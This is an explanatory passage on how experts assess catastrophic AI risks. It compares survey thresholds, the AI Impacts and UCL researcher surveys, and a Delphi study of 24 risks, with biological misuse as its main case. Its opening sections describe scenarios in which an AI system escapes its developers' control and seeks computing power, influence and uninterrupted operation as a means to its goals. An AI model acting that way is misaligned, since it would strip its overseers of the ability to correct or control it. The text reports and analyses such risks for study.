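# Expert agreement and disagreement about catastrophic AI risks, with biological weapons as the main case

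## What "catastrophe", "expert" and "consensus" mean here

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, or help people cause it. In one scenario, a small group uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon. In another, an AI system escapes its developers' control and acquires money, computing power and influence. Other scenarios involve cyberattacks on power grids or banks, a company or government that uses AI to take lasting control of a country, and false information so widespread that it severely impairs public decision-making.

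No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Researchers have instead collected expert opinion through surveys, forecasting contests and panels. Many experts have also signed open letters or helped write official reports. Some people cite the results to show that experts agree AI could cause a disaster, and others cite them to show that experts do not agree. Many participants in this debate regard biological weapons as the AI danger that experts most widely accept.

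This disagreement is partly about the risks themselves and partly about what people mean by their words. Some authors set the threshold for a catastrophe at fifty casualties, others at hundreds of millions of deaths. The experts in one survey may have little training in common with those in another. Two people who both call a risk serious may give probabilities for it that differ by a factor of 500.

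### The size of a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, sets a low threshold for catastrophe. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (archive copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

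Researchers usually reserve "catastrophe" for very large-scale harm, but their thresholds differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 AI risks and gave more than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial loss, as examples of catastrophic harm. A 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity had a far higher threshold. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years, which today means over 800 million. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also set the threshold at about a tenth of humanity, but they count everyone the event affects, including survivors.

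The tournament's threshold of 800 million deaths is 16 million times California's threshold of 50 casualties. Any event that kills 800 million people also kills 50, so a person's probability should stay level or fall as the threshold rises. Someone can therefore consistently put the chance of a Californian catastrophe at 30 per cent and the chance of a tournament catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. A forecast for the next five years should likewise be lower than one for the rest of the century.

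Thresholds in money complicate the comparison further. A financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify under the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, but would fall far short of the tournament's threshold. Their scale also had to cover damage to democracy, rights and privacy, which have no unit of measurement. Saeri and colleagues concede that harms in the same category may not be equally severe. For example, they put an authoritarian regime that nobody could remove in the same category as 1 million deaths, but it might belong with 100 million.

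Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. It differs from catastrophic risk because recovery would be impossible. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, but Grey and Segerie class it as a catastrophe because European society eventually rebuilt itself. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, since a regime or an AI system that people could never remove would be enough. A survey question about extinction therefore covers fewer outcomes than one about existential risk. The tournament's organisers defined extinction as any fall in the human population below 5,000.

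### Misuse, misalignment and power-seeking

Researchers also sort the risks by cause. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with AI's help, as when a criminal uses a model to write malicious software. The AI system may work exactly as its makers designed it to. The risk depends on how much the system adds to what the person could already do, which specialists call uplift.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Power-seeking means that an AI system acquires resources, influence or freedom from human control as a means to its aims. The term does not imply a human-like wish to dominate. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. Extra computing power and uninterrupted operation would help it meet its target, as they would with almost any other target.

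The categories overlap, which affects any ranking of risks. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, one category covered weapons and cyberattacks, where a person uses AI as a tool. Another covered dangerous capabilities, which might do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would fit both. If the researchers had merged the two categories, or given biology its own, the ranking might have been different even with the same expert opinions.

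### Who the experts are

No profession is dedicated to AI catastrophe as seismology is to earthquakes, so each research team has to decide whom to ask. Saeri and colleagues accepted people who had either worked for at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, government AI agency or policy institute, or made at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They invited people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and opened a public form where anyone could volunteer. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks they felt they knew enough about, so each of the 24 risks received between 34 and 163 ratings. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts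 do.

Machine-learning researchers build and train AI systems, and they know best what those systems can do and how they fail. But few have studied terrorism, epidemics or the collapse of states. A researcher may be good at judging how fast models will improve but have no special insight into whether a would-be attacker could carry out the laboratory work a model described.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. They know the arguments about misalignment in more detail than most machine-learning researchers, and they run many of the experiments that test for it. But people tend to enter the field because they already find the danger plausible, so a high average estimate of the risk among them partly reflects who chose that career.

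Biosecurity specialists work to prevent and contain natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. They know what practical obstacles an attacker would face, how earlier weapons programmes fared and how quickly health authorities could respond. They depend on others to judge the pace of AI progress, much as an AI engineer depends on them for the biology.

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. They have shown that they can weigh evidence without favouring a pet subject, but it is uncertain whether that skill carries over to new technology or to the year 2100. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and its organisers later scored 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term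 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters did so by more. Grey and Segerie describe a similar, earlier error by professional forecasters, who predicted in 2021 that the best AI model would score 12.7 per cent on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 per cent.

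Company leaders see models, test results and plans that outsiders do not. They also have money at stake, and it is hard to tell whether that leads them to understate or overstate the danger. A chief executive might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make the company's product seem powerful.

Even people with almost the same training disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In Grey and Segerie's list of public estimates, Bengio puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20 per cent, Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent and LeCun below 0.01 per cent. The figures are only loosely comparable, because many people on the list gave no date for the catastrophe and did not mean the same thing by it. Still, differences of wording can hardly explain a gap of a thousandfold or more between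 scientists who know the same technology.

### Four kinds of agreement

Experts can agree on whether a risk deserves concern, how probable it is, how it ranks against other risks, or what to do about it. They can agree on one of these questions and still disagree on the others, as a hypothetical panel shows.

Suppose that ten experts each estimate the chance that AI will cause the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their answers, in per cent, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50. The median, which is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, is 3.5 per cent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 118.7, divided by ten, or about 11.9 per cent. The three highest answers account for 100 of the 118.7 points. If the highest rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the mean would rise to about 15.9 per cent and the median would not change. When estimates differ by factors rather than by a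 few points, some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together, or about 2.6 per cent here.

The panel's average estimate of the chance of disaster is 12 per cent, but most of its members put the chance at 5 per cent or less, and the highest answer is 500 times the lowest. Reporting only the average or the majority view would be accurate but would leave out how widely the answers vary.

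All ten could still sign a letter calling the risk a serious matter for governments. Even the two who answered 0.1 per cent would have reason to sign, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 800 million people amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, and governments spend heavily to prevent smaller losses. The letter would reflect real agreement that the risk deserves concern, but a reader who inferred that the signatories think a catastrophe is likely would be wrong about most of them.

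How members rank AI against other dangers is a separate question from how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The member who answered 20 per cent may think nuclear war is even more likely, while the member who answered 0.5 may regard AI as the greatest danger in the world. Members can also agree about the risk and disagree about what to do. Of the two most worried members, one might want a worldwide halt to the training of larger models, and the other might want her own country to speed up, for fear that a less careful rival will build them first. The whole panel might still support synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on orders and customers, because it costs little and would help against attackers who never use an AI system.

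Real panels divide in similar ways. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, the answers showed what the researchers called "dispersion rather than consensus". Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts picked it. The experts agreed far more about who should act, and mostly named governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. The researchers did not ask which measures would work.

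Experts can disagree about facts or about values. Which groups a risk would hurt is largely a factual question that better data could in principle settle. Who should bear the responsibility depends on how one assigns blame along a chain of companies and users, so two experts with the same data could disagree about it indefinitely.

### When agreement is evidence

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that people who cannot check experts' reasoning still have a reason to believe what the experts agree on when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. This conclusion requires first ruling out that the experts reached the right answer by luck, that something misled all of them, and that they agreed for a purpose other than truth.

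Miller gives historical examples of the last two. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also earned more from long-term treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all favoured the same mistake.

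Miller proposes three conditions to rule out such explanations. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. And the group must be socially diverse enough that a common interest or background could not alone have produced the agreement.

A 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo illustrates the need for shared terms. According to one account Miller cites, the delegates could agree because phrases such as "reproductive rights" were open to several readings. To illustrate the need for diversity, he imagines that many different types of studies all found passive smoking harmless, and that an outsider then learned tobacco companies had paid for every one. The evidence would still appear to converge, but the industry's money would explain the consensus better than knowledge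 would.

Consensus does not require unanimity. Miller imagines 100 people, each with a 95 per cent chance of believing some claim. The probability that all 100 believe it is about 0.6 per cent, but the probability that at least 90 do is almost 99 per cent. We should therefore expect a few dissenters even when the evidence is strong.

Other philosophers dispute the conditions, and Miller reviews the main rival views in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Jacob Stegenga holds that rigorous methods for assessing all the available evidence can be enough, and that diversity is useful but not necessary. Miriam Solomon is more sceptical of consensus and thinks it justified only in the rare case where one theory has all the empirical success. Miller also covers studies of discussion. Some suggest that critical debate leads groups towards the truth, and others that it drives them to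 extremes, which is why Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would rather combine judgements that people have formed separately. The same concern applies to the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several anonymous rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. If their answers converge, they may have corrected their errors or only drifted towards the group.

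Opinion about AI catastrophe only partly meets Miller's conditions. The differing thresholds show that experts do not yet share definitions of the terms. The evidence is of several types, including laboratory experiments, tests of AI models and theoretical arguments, but none of it is an observation of an AI catastrophe. Many experts have also read the same few influential arguments, so a statement signed by a thousand of them may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent investigations. Geographical diversity was limited in the study by Saeri and colleagues, where 79 per cent of participants came from Europe or North America. However, people from rival companies, universities and governments at least agree that the risk deserves concern, and no single interest obviously explains that agreement.

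According to Miller, a claim may still be true when the consensus on it fails his tests, and the experts may have excellent reasons for it. But their agreement gives an outsider no extra reason to believe the claim, so the outsider has to look at the experts' reasons.

### The comparison with climate change

Campaigners sometimes cite the consensus on human-caused climate change as the model of expert agreement. It meets Miller's conditions well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has called human influence on warming "unequivocal". According to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021), the Earth's surface was 1.09 °C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900, give or take about a tenth of a degree, and each of the last four decades was warmer than any earlier one since 1850. The IPCC drew on direct observations, records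 of past climates and computer models, which agreed even though they could have contradicted one another.

The panel's confidence also grew as evidence came in. Its previous assessment had used the phrase "extremely likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 95 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*. Published research shows hardly any dissent. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) examined 3,000 papers and found four that were sceptical.

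Climate scientists reached this agreement about something measurable that is already happening. Experts on AI catastrophe are estimating the chance of an event that has never occurred, and each estimate depends on several guesses about future technology, human motives and how governments would respond. A 99 per cent consensus on such a number would be very surprising, so its absence doesn't mean that the experts are incompetent or the danger is imaginary.

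The climate consensus is also narrow. It is that humans are warming the planet. It doesn't include a probability that warming will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, or settle whether governments should tax carbon or build nuclear power stations. A fair comparison would be with the parts of the AI question that researchers can measure now, such as whether people with access to an AI model perform biological laboratory tasks better than people without it.

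## Which risks AI researchers say deserve concern

Two large surveys of AI researchers, less than a year apart, seem to conflict, but they asked such different questions that their results could both be true of the same people. In October 2023, 73 per cent of the researchers who rated a list of dangers said that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than half gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the summer of 2024, only 3.4 per cent of the researchers in the other survey named existential risk as what most worried them about AI. Quoting only one of the surveys can make AI researchers seem either afraid of a catastrophe or unconcerned about it.

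### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results, and a journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) appeared under the same title in October 2025. For the 2023 survey, the team looked up everyone who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and found 18,459 working email addresses. It offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the invitation did not mention risk. The team received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions.

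A group of 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, choosing from none, a little, substantial or extreme. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73 per cent each for dangerous groups making powerful tools and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 per cent for worsening economic inequality.

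In one scenario, an example of misalignment, a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right". Grace and colleagues show the level of concern about this scenario only as a bar in a chart, without a percentage. They report that more than 30 per cent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about every scenario, and this one was outside the top five, so its share was between 30 and 71 per cent. The chart ranks the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme", and this one comes seventh. A similar scenario, in which powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and people lose much of their say in decisions, comes tenth.

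The scenario of dangerous groups making powerful tools falls to fifth place in that chart, behind authoritarian control and inequality. Even within one survey, then, the rank of the scenario closest to biological attack depends on whether one counts concerns rated only as substantial. The scenario is also broader than biology, since engineered viruses were only an example and a respondent thinking of malicious software could have given it the same rating.

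The ratings don't show whether respondents found a scenario likely, disastrous or both, as the researchers who ran the survey acknowledge. A respondent might think that false information is certain to spread and will do moderate harm, and that an engineered virus is improbable but would kill millions, and rate both as substantial concerns. The 86 per cent for false information therefore doesn't mean that researchers consider it the greatest catastrophic risk. If acceptance is measured by how many AI researchers think a danger deserves serious concern, false information was more widely accepted as a risk in 2023 than biological misuse, which in turn drew more concern than badly set goals.

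### Extinction and the pursuit of power

The survey also asked about the worst outcomes in two ways. One question asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The other question, which had three randomly assigned versions, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

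| What respondents estimated | Replies | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

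Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the median and mean estimates were both higher among the people who read the version about losing control. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random samples of the same population should not differ in this direction. The gap in the means is larger than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The figures are better evidence that many researchers take extinction seriously than of how probable it is.

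Many respondents were unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who expected bad outcomes, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

The researchers were more doubtful about power-seeking. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was an even chance or higher for every trait except "take actions to attain power". 82 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69 per cent thought the same about systems often behaving in surprising ways.

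That result matters because a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on AI systems seeking power. But it doesn't conflict with the extinction estimates. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance that AI systems will seek power, and a one-in-six chance of disaster if they do, would put the chance of disaster from power-seeking at 5 per cent.

Many respondents also accepted that misalignment is a real technical problem. They read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a very capable AI system may carry out a request to the letter and still not give people what they want. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than those other problems.

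About 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. They were divided on how fast AI should advance over the next five years: 35 per cent said a slower pace would make them most optimistic for humanity, 27 per cent the current pace and 38 per cent a faster one. And 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so some respondents evidently supported more safety research while thinking that much of the public concern was mistaken.

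### The London survey of 2024

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked AI researchers about their concerns without asking them to predict anything. The team found researchers through 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects that had appeared in an online repository since 2020. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 it invited 99,516 of these researchers, without offering payment. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Just over three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

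Survey respondents answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each reply. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent. Incorrect or inappropriate use had 9.9 per cent, misinformation 8.8 per cent, the effect on jobs 7.1 per cent and hype about AI 5.1 per cent. Alignment and control had 4.0 per cent, concentration of power 3.9 per cent and existential risk 3.4 per cent.

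The 10.6 per cent figure does not measure concern about biological attack, because none of the categories was specifically about biology or weapons. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular case. The malicious users they had in mind could have been terrorists, fraudsters, armies or companies. One respondent in the category mentioned "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" and said they did not fear a rogue superintelligence.

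The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the subject. Besides alignment and existential risk, it had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Together the five come to 12.0 per cent, more than the share for malicious use. That total may count some replies twice, and not everyone who worried about advanced AI had a catastrophe in mind. But if the team had used one broad category for the dangers of advanced AI, it could have reported that as the leading worry. Combining categories also raises the figure for misuse, since nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam concedes that the figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

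Respondents' main concerns also depended partly on how capable they expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. The survey left the term undefined, but it usually means AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Hype was the main worry of 2 per cent of those who agreed and 10 per cent of the others.

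### Why a list and a blank box give different answers

The London survey isolates the effect of question format because the same people answered both kinds of question. Besides filling in the blank box, they ticked the harms they thought possible on a list borrowed from a survey of the British public. They most often ticked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In the blank box, the figures were 8.8 per cent for misinformation, 4.0 per cent for privacy, 1.2 per cent for security and 0.9 per cent for fraud. Many researchers agreed that AI could help criminals, but few thought of crime first when they had to name a concern themselves.

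Survey respondents who are given a list of risks see dangers they might not have thought of, and they can endorse as many as they like. In the AI Impacts survey, the shares of respondents who gave high ratings to the five leading scenarios add up to 382 per cent, so the average respondent rated almost four of the five highly. Respondents could say that one scenario deserves substantial concern without rating any other lower. High ratings are therefore weak evidence of what researchers would put first if money or attention were short.

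A survey question about the single greatest worry makes respondents choose one risk, but it doesn't record their other concerns. A hundred researchers might all put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent and also expect AI to destroy millions of jobs within a few years. If they all answered "jobs", the survey would record no concern about extinction. Another hundred might put the chance at only 1 per cent but consider extinction far graver than any other risk. If they all answered "extinction", they would appear more worried about it than the first group, even though they think it less likely.

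The 3.4 per cent is the share of researchers who put existential risk first when asked an open question in mid-2024. It doesn't measure how many believe in that risk or how probable they think it is. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their results fit that reading, as does the 87 per cent who thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But nearly half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey, who also expected more good than harm, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

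The studies also test for different kinds of agreement. AI Impacts found that most researchers think several risks deserve serious concern. The London team found no agreement on which risk ranks first, and Saeri and colleagues found none when they let their experts pick three.

### The dispute over wording

Some AI researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey as soon as the results appeared. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe AI is an existential threat. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued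 that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, and that such speculation distracts from more urgent problems.

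In a related criticism, the London team argued that the survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability conceals how uncertain they are and how differently they think about risk. The team also pointed out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and should be treated as rough estimates. But she says the survey refutes the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if it were true. She adds that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also addresses the order of the questions, noting that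 half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

The results count against one of Dietterich's points. Only the question about long-run outcomes included an instruction to assume that the machines would exist, and it had the lowest mean of the four, at 9 per cent. The questions about extinction or disempowerment had no such instruction, and their means were between 14 and 19 per cent. If the assumption had inflated the estimates, one would expect the long-run question to have a higher mean than the others.

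His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. The higher estimates for loss of control suggest that people did not work through the probabilities systematically. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament also ran an experiment that gives reason for caution. They asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million.

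Grace doubts that this affected her respondents much. She argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also gave answers well above 5 per cent, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny chance. This seems right for people who have a small number in mind and express it badly, but some respondents may have had no number in mind until they reached the question.

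Grace also concedes that "extinction or disempowerment" is too broad. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of a world in which people survive but no longer control their future, and some of their written comments suggest that they were. Saying that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction therefore overstates the survey's findings.

### Who replied

How far these surveys generalise also depends on what the people who did not respond think. AI Impacts gives the London survey a response rate of 4 per cent, and the London team reports 7.6 per cent. Both are correct, because the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people it invited, while 7,595 people, or 7.6 per cent, started the survey. AI Impacts counted everyone who entered an answer to reach its own rate of 15 per cent, so the fairest comparison is with 7.6 per cent, which is still only about half as high.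 Grace adds that the London team reported no attempt to measure whether the people who replied differed from those who did not, and that it left out a fifth of the completed surveys. The London team says that some self-selection is likely.

AI Impacts did look for such differences by comparing samples of people who had and had not replied. It found that researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average, women 66 per cent, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69 per cent. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had suspected that junior people would be over-represented, and the lower reply rate among highly cited people supports her suspicion. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have ranked the dangers differently.

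The more serious worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to answer. Grace points to respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent.

The opposite bias is harder to rule out, because some people refuse on principle to answer, as Dietterich did. In the question about long-run outcomes, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad one at least a 5 per cent chance. Suppose some non-respondents stayed away because they think there is no danger, and the rest would have answered as the respondents did. The true median would then fall below 5 per cent only if the objectors made up more than about one in six of the non-respondents. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their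 reasons in 2024, only twelve answered, far too few to settle the matter. Two of them, or one in six, mentioned wanting to avoid the consequences they expected from such research. Grace writes that this tiny poll suggests a share of something like 10 per cent, which would leave the median unchanged, and she thinks even that unlikely.

Critics have also questioned the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that much of the money went to the respondents, to reduce bias, and that her team could easily have found other funders.

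Self-selected respondents can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard University. They answered nearly the same question AI Impacts had used, and their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. The paper attributes the difference from the AI Impacts result partly to self-selection and partly to small changes in the question and AI progress since 2023. The possible bias in the AI Impacts survey looks modest by comparison.

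### Other surveys and later opinion

Opinion also varied widely in smaller surveys. Grace and colleagues report that 36 per cent of computational linguistics researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, while 64 per cent disagreed. Only 327 people took part, about 5 per cent of those the survey was aimed at. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, less than half the AI Impacts figure.

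The AAAI surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. To people with that view, the more extreme dangers may seem to depend on a breakthrough that nobody has made yet. Even so, 77 per cent of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing general intelligence directly.

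Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about the risks and benefits of AI and used a statistical method to group those whose answers followed similar patterns. The largest group, at 40.9 per cent, was ambivalent, meaning that its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8 per cent were ambiguous, 20.6 per cent positive and 9.5 per cent sceptical. Hardly any were indifferent. Among the general public, only 21.2 per cent were ambivalent and 4.4 per cent positive. The ambivalent scientists would look like pessimists in a survey that asked only about risks and like enthusiasts in one that asked only about benefits.

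All of these figures record what researchers thought at the time, and some opinions have changed quickly. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date was 2047, but the median estimates of the risk of extinction were the same. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, which would show whether those estimates have held, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

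*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, only 35 per cent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Researchers may well have grown more concerned, but the two results are only loosely comparable, because a person can feel more hopeful about slower progress without wanting anyone to impose it.

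## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Several studies have asked experts to estimate the probability of an AI disaster, which is hard to infer from their levels of concern or support for a slowdown. The estimates range from a fraction of 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent, and much of that range reflects differences in the events the experts were asked about. One panel of AI experts estimated a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same panel put the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity at between 1 and 5 per cent, depending on how fast AI advances.

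### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covers the shortest period and has some of the highest estimates. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by how likely they thought each was between 2025 and 2030. The middle level, "substantial", covered 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" began at a million deaths or $100 billion. The experts answered once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. The researchers deliberately kept the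 second description short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | shown only in a chart | 9% |
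| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Each percentage is the average across the experts who rated that risk (84 for weapons and cyberattacks). The intervals show roughly how much an average might change with a different sample of similar people. They don't show how much individual experts disagreed, and the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few risks means little.

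The experts gave lower estimates for every risk when they assumed mitigation, but none fell below 5 per cent. The biggest drops were among the highest estimates. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or whether high estimates had further to fall.

The 21 per cent chance of catastrophe on this scale includes outcomes other than a million deaths. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to go by whichever kind reached the highest level. A total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic. With mitigation, the estimate for environmental harm from the energy and materials that AI consumes was 12 per cent, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. Only 34 people rated the environmental risk, but that result would be very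 odd if they had been thinking mainly of deaths.

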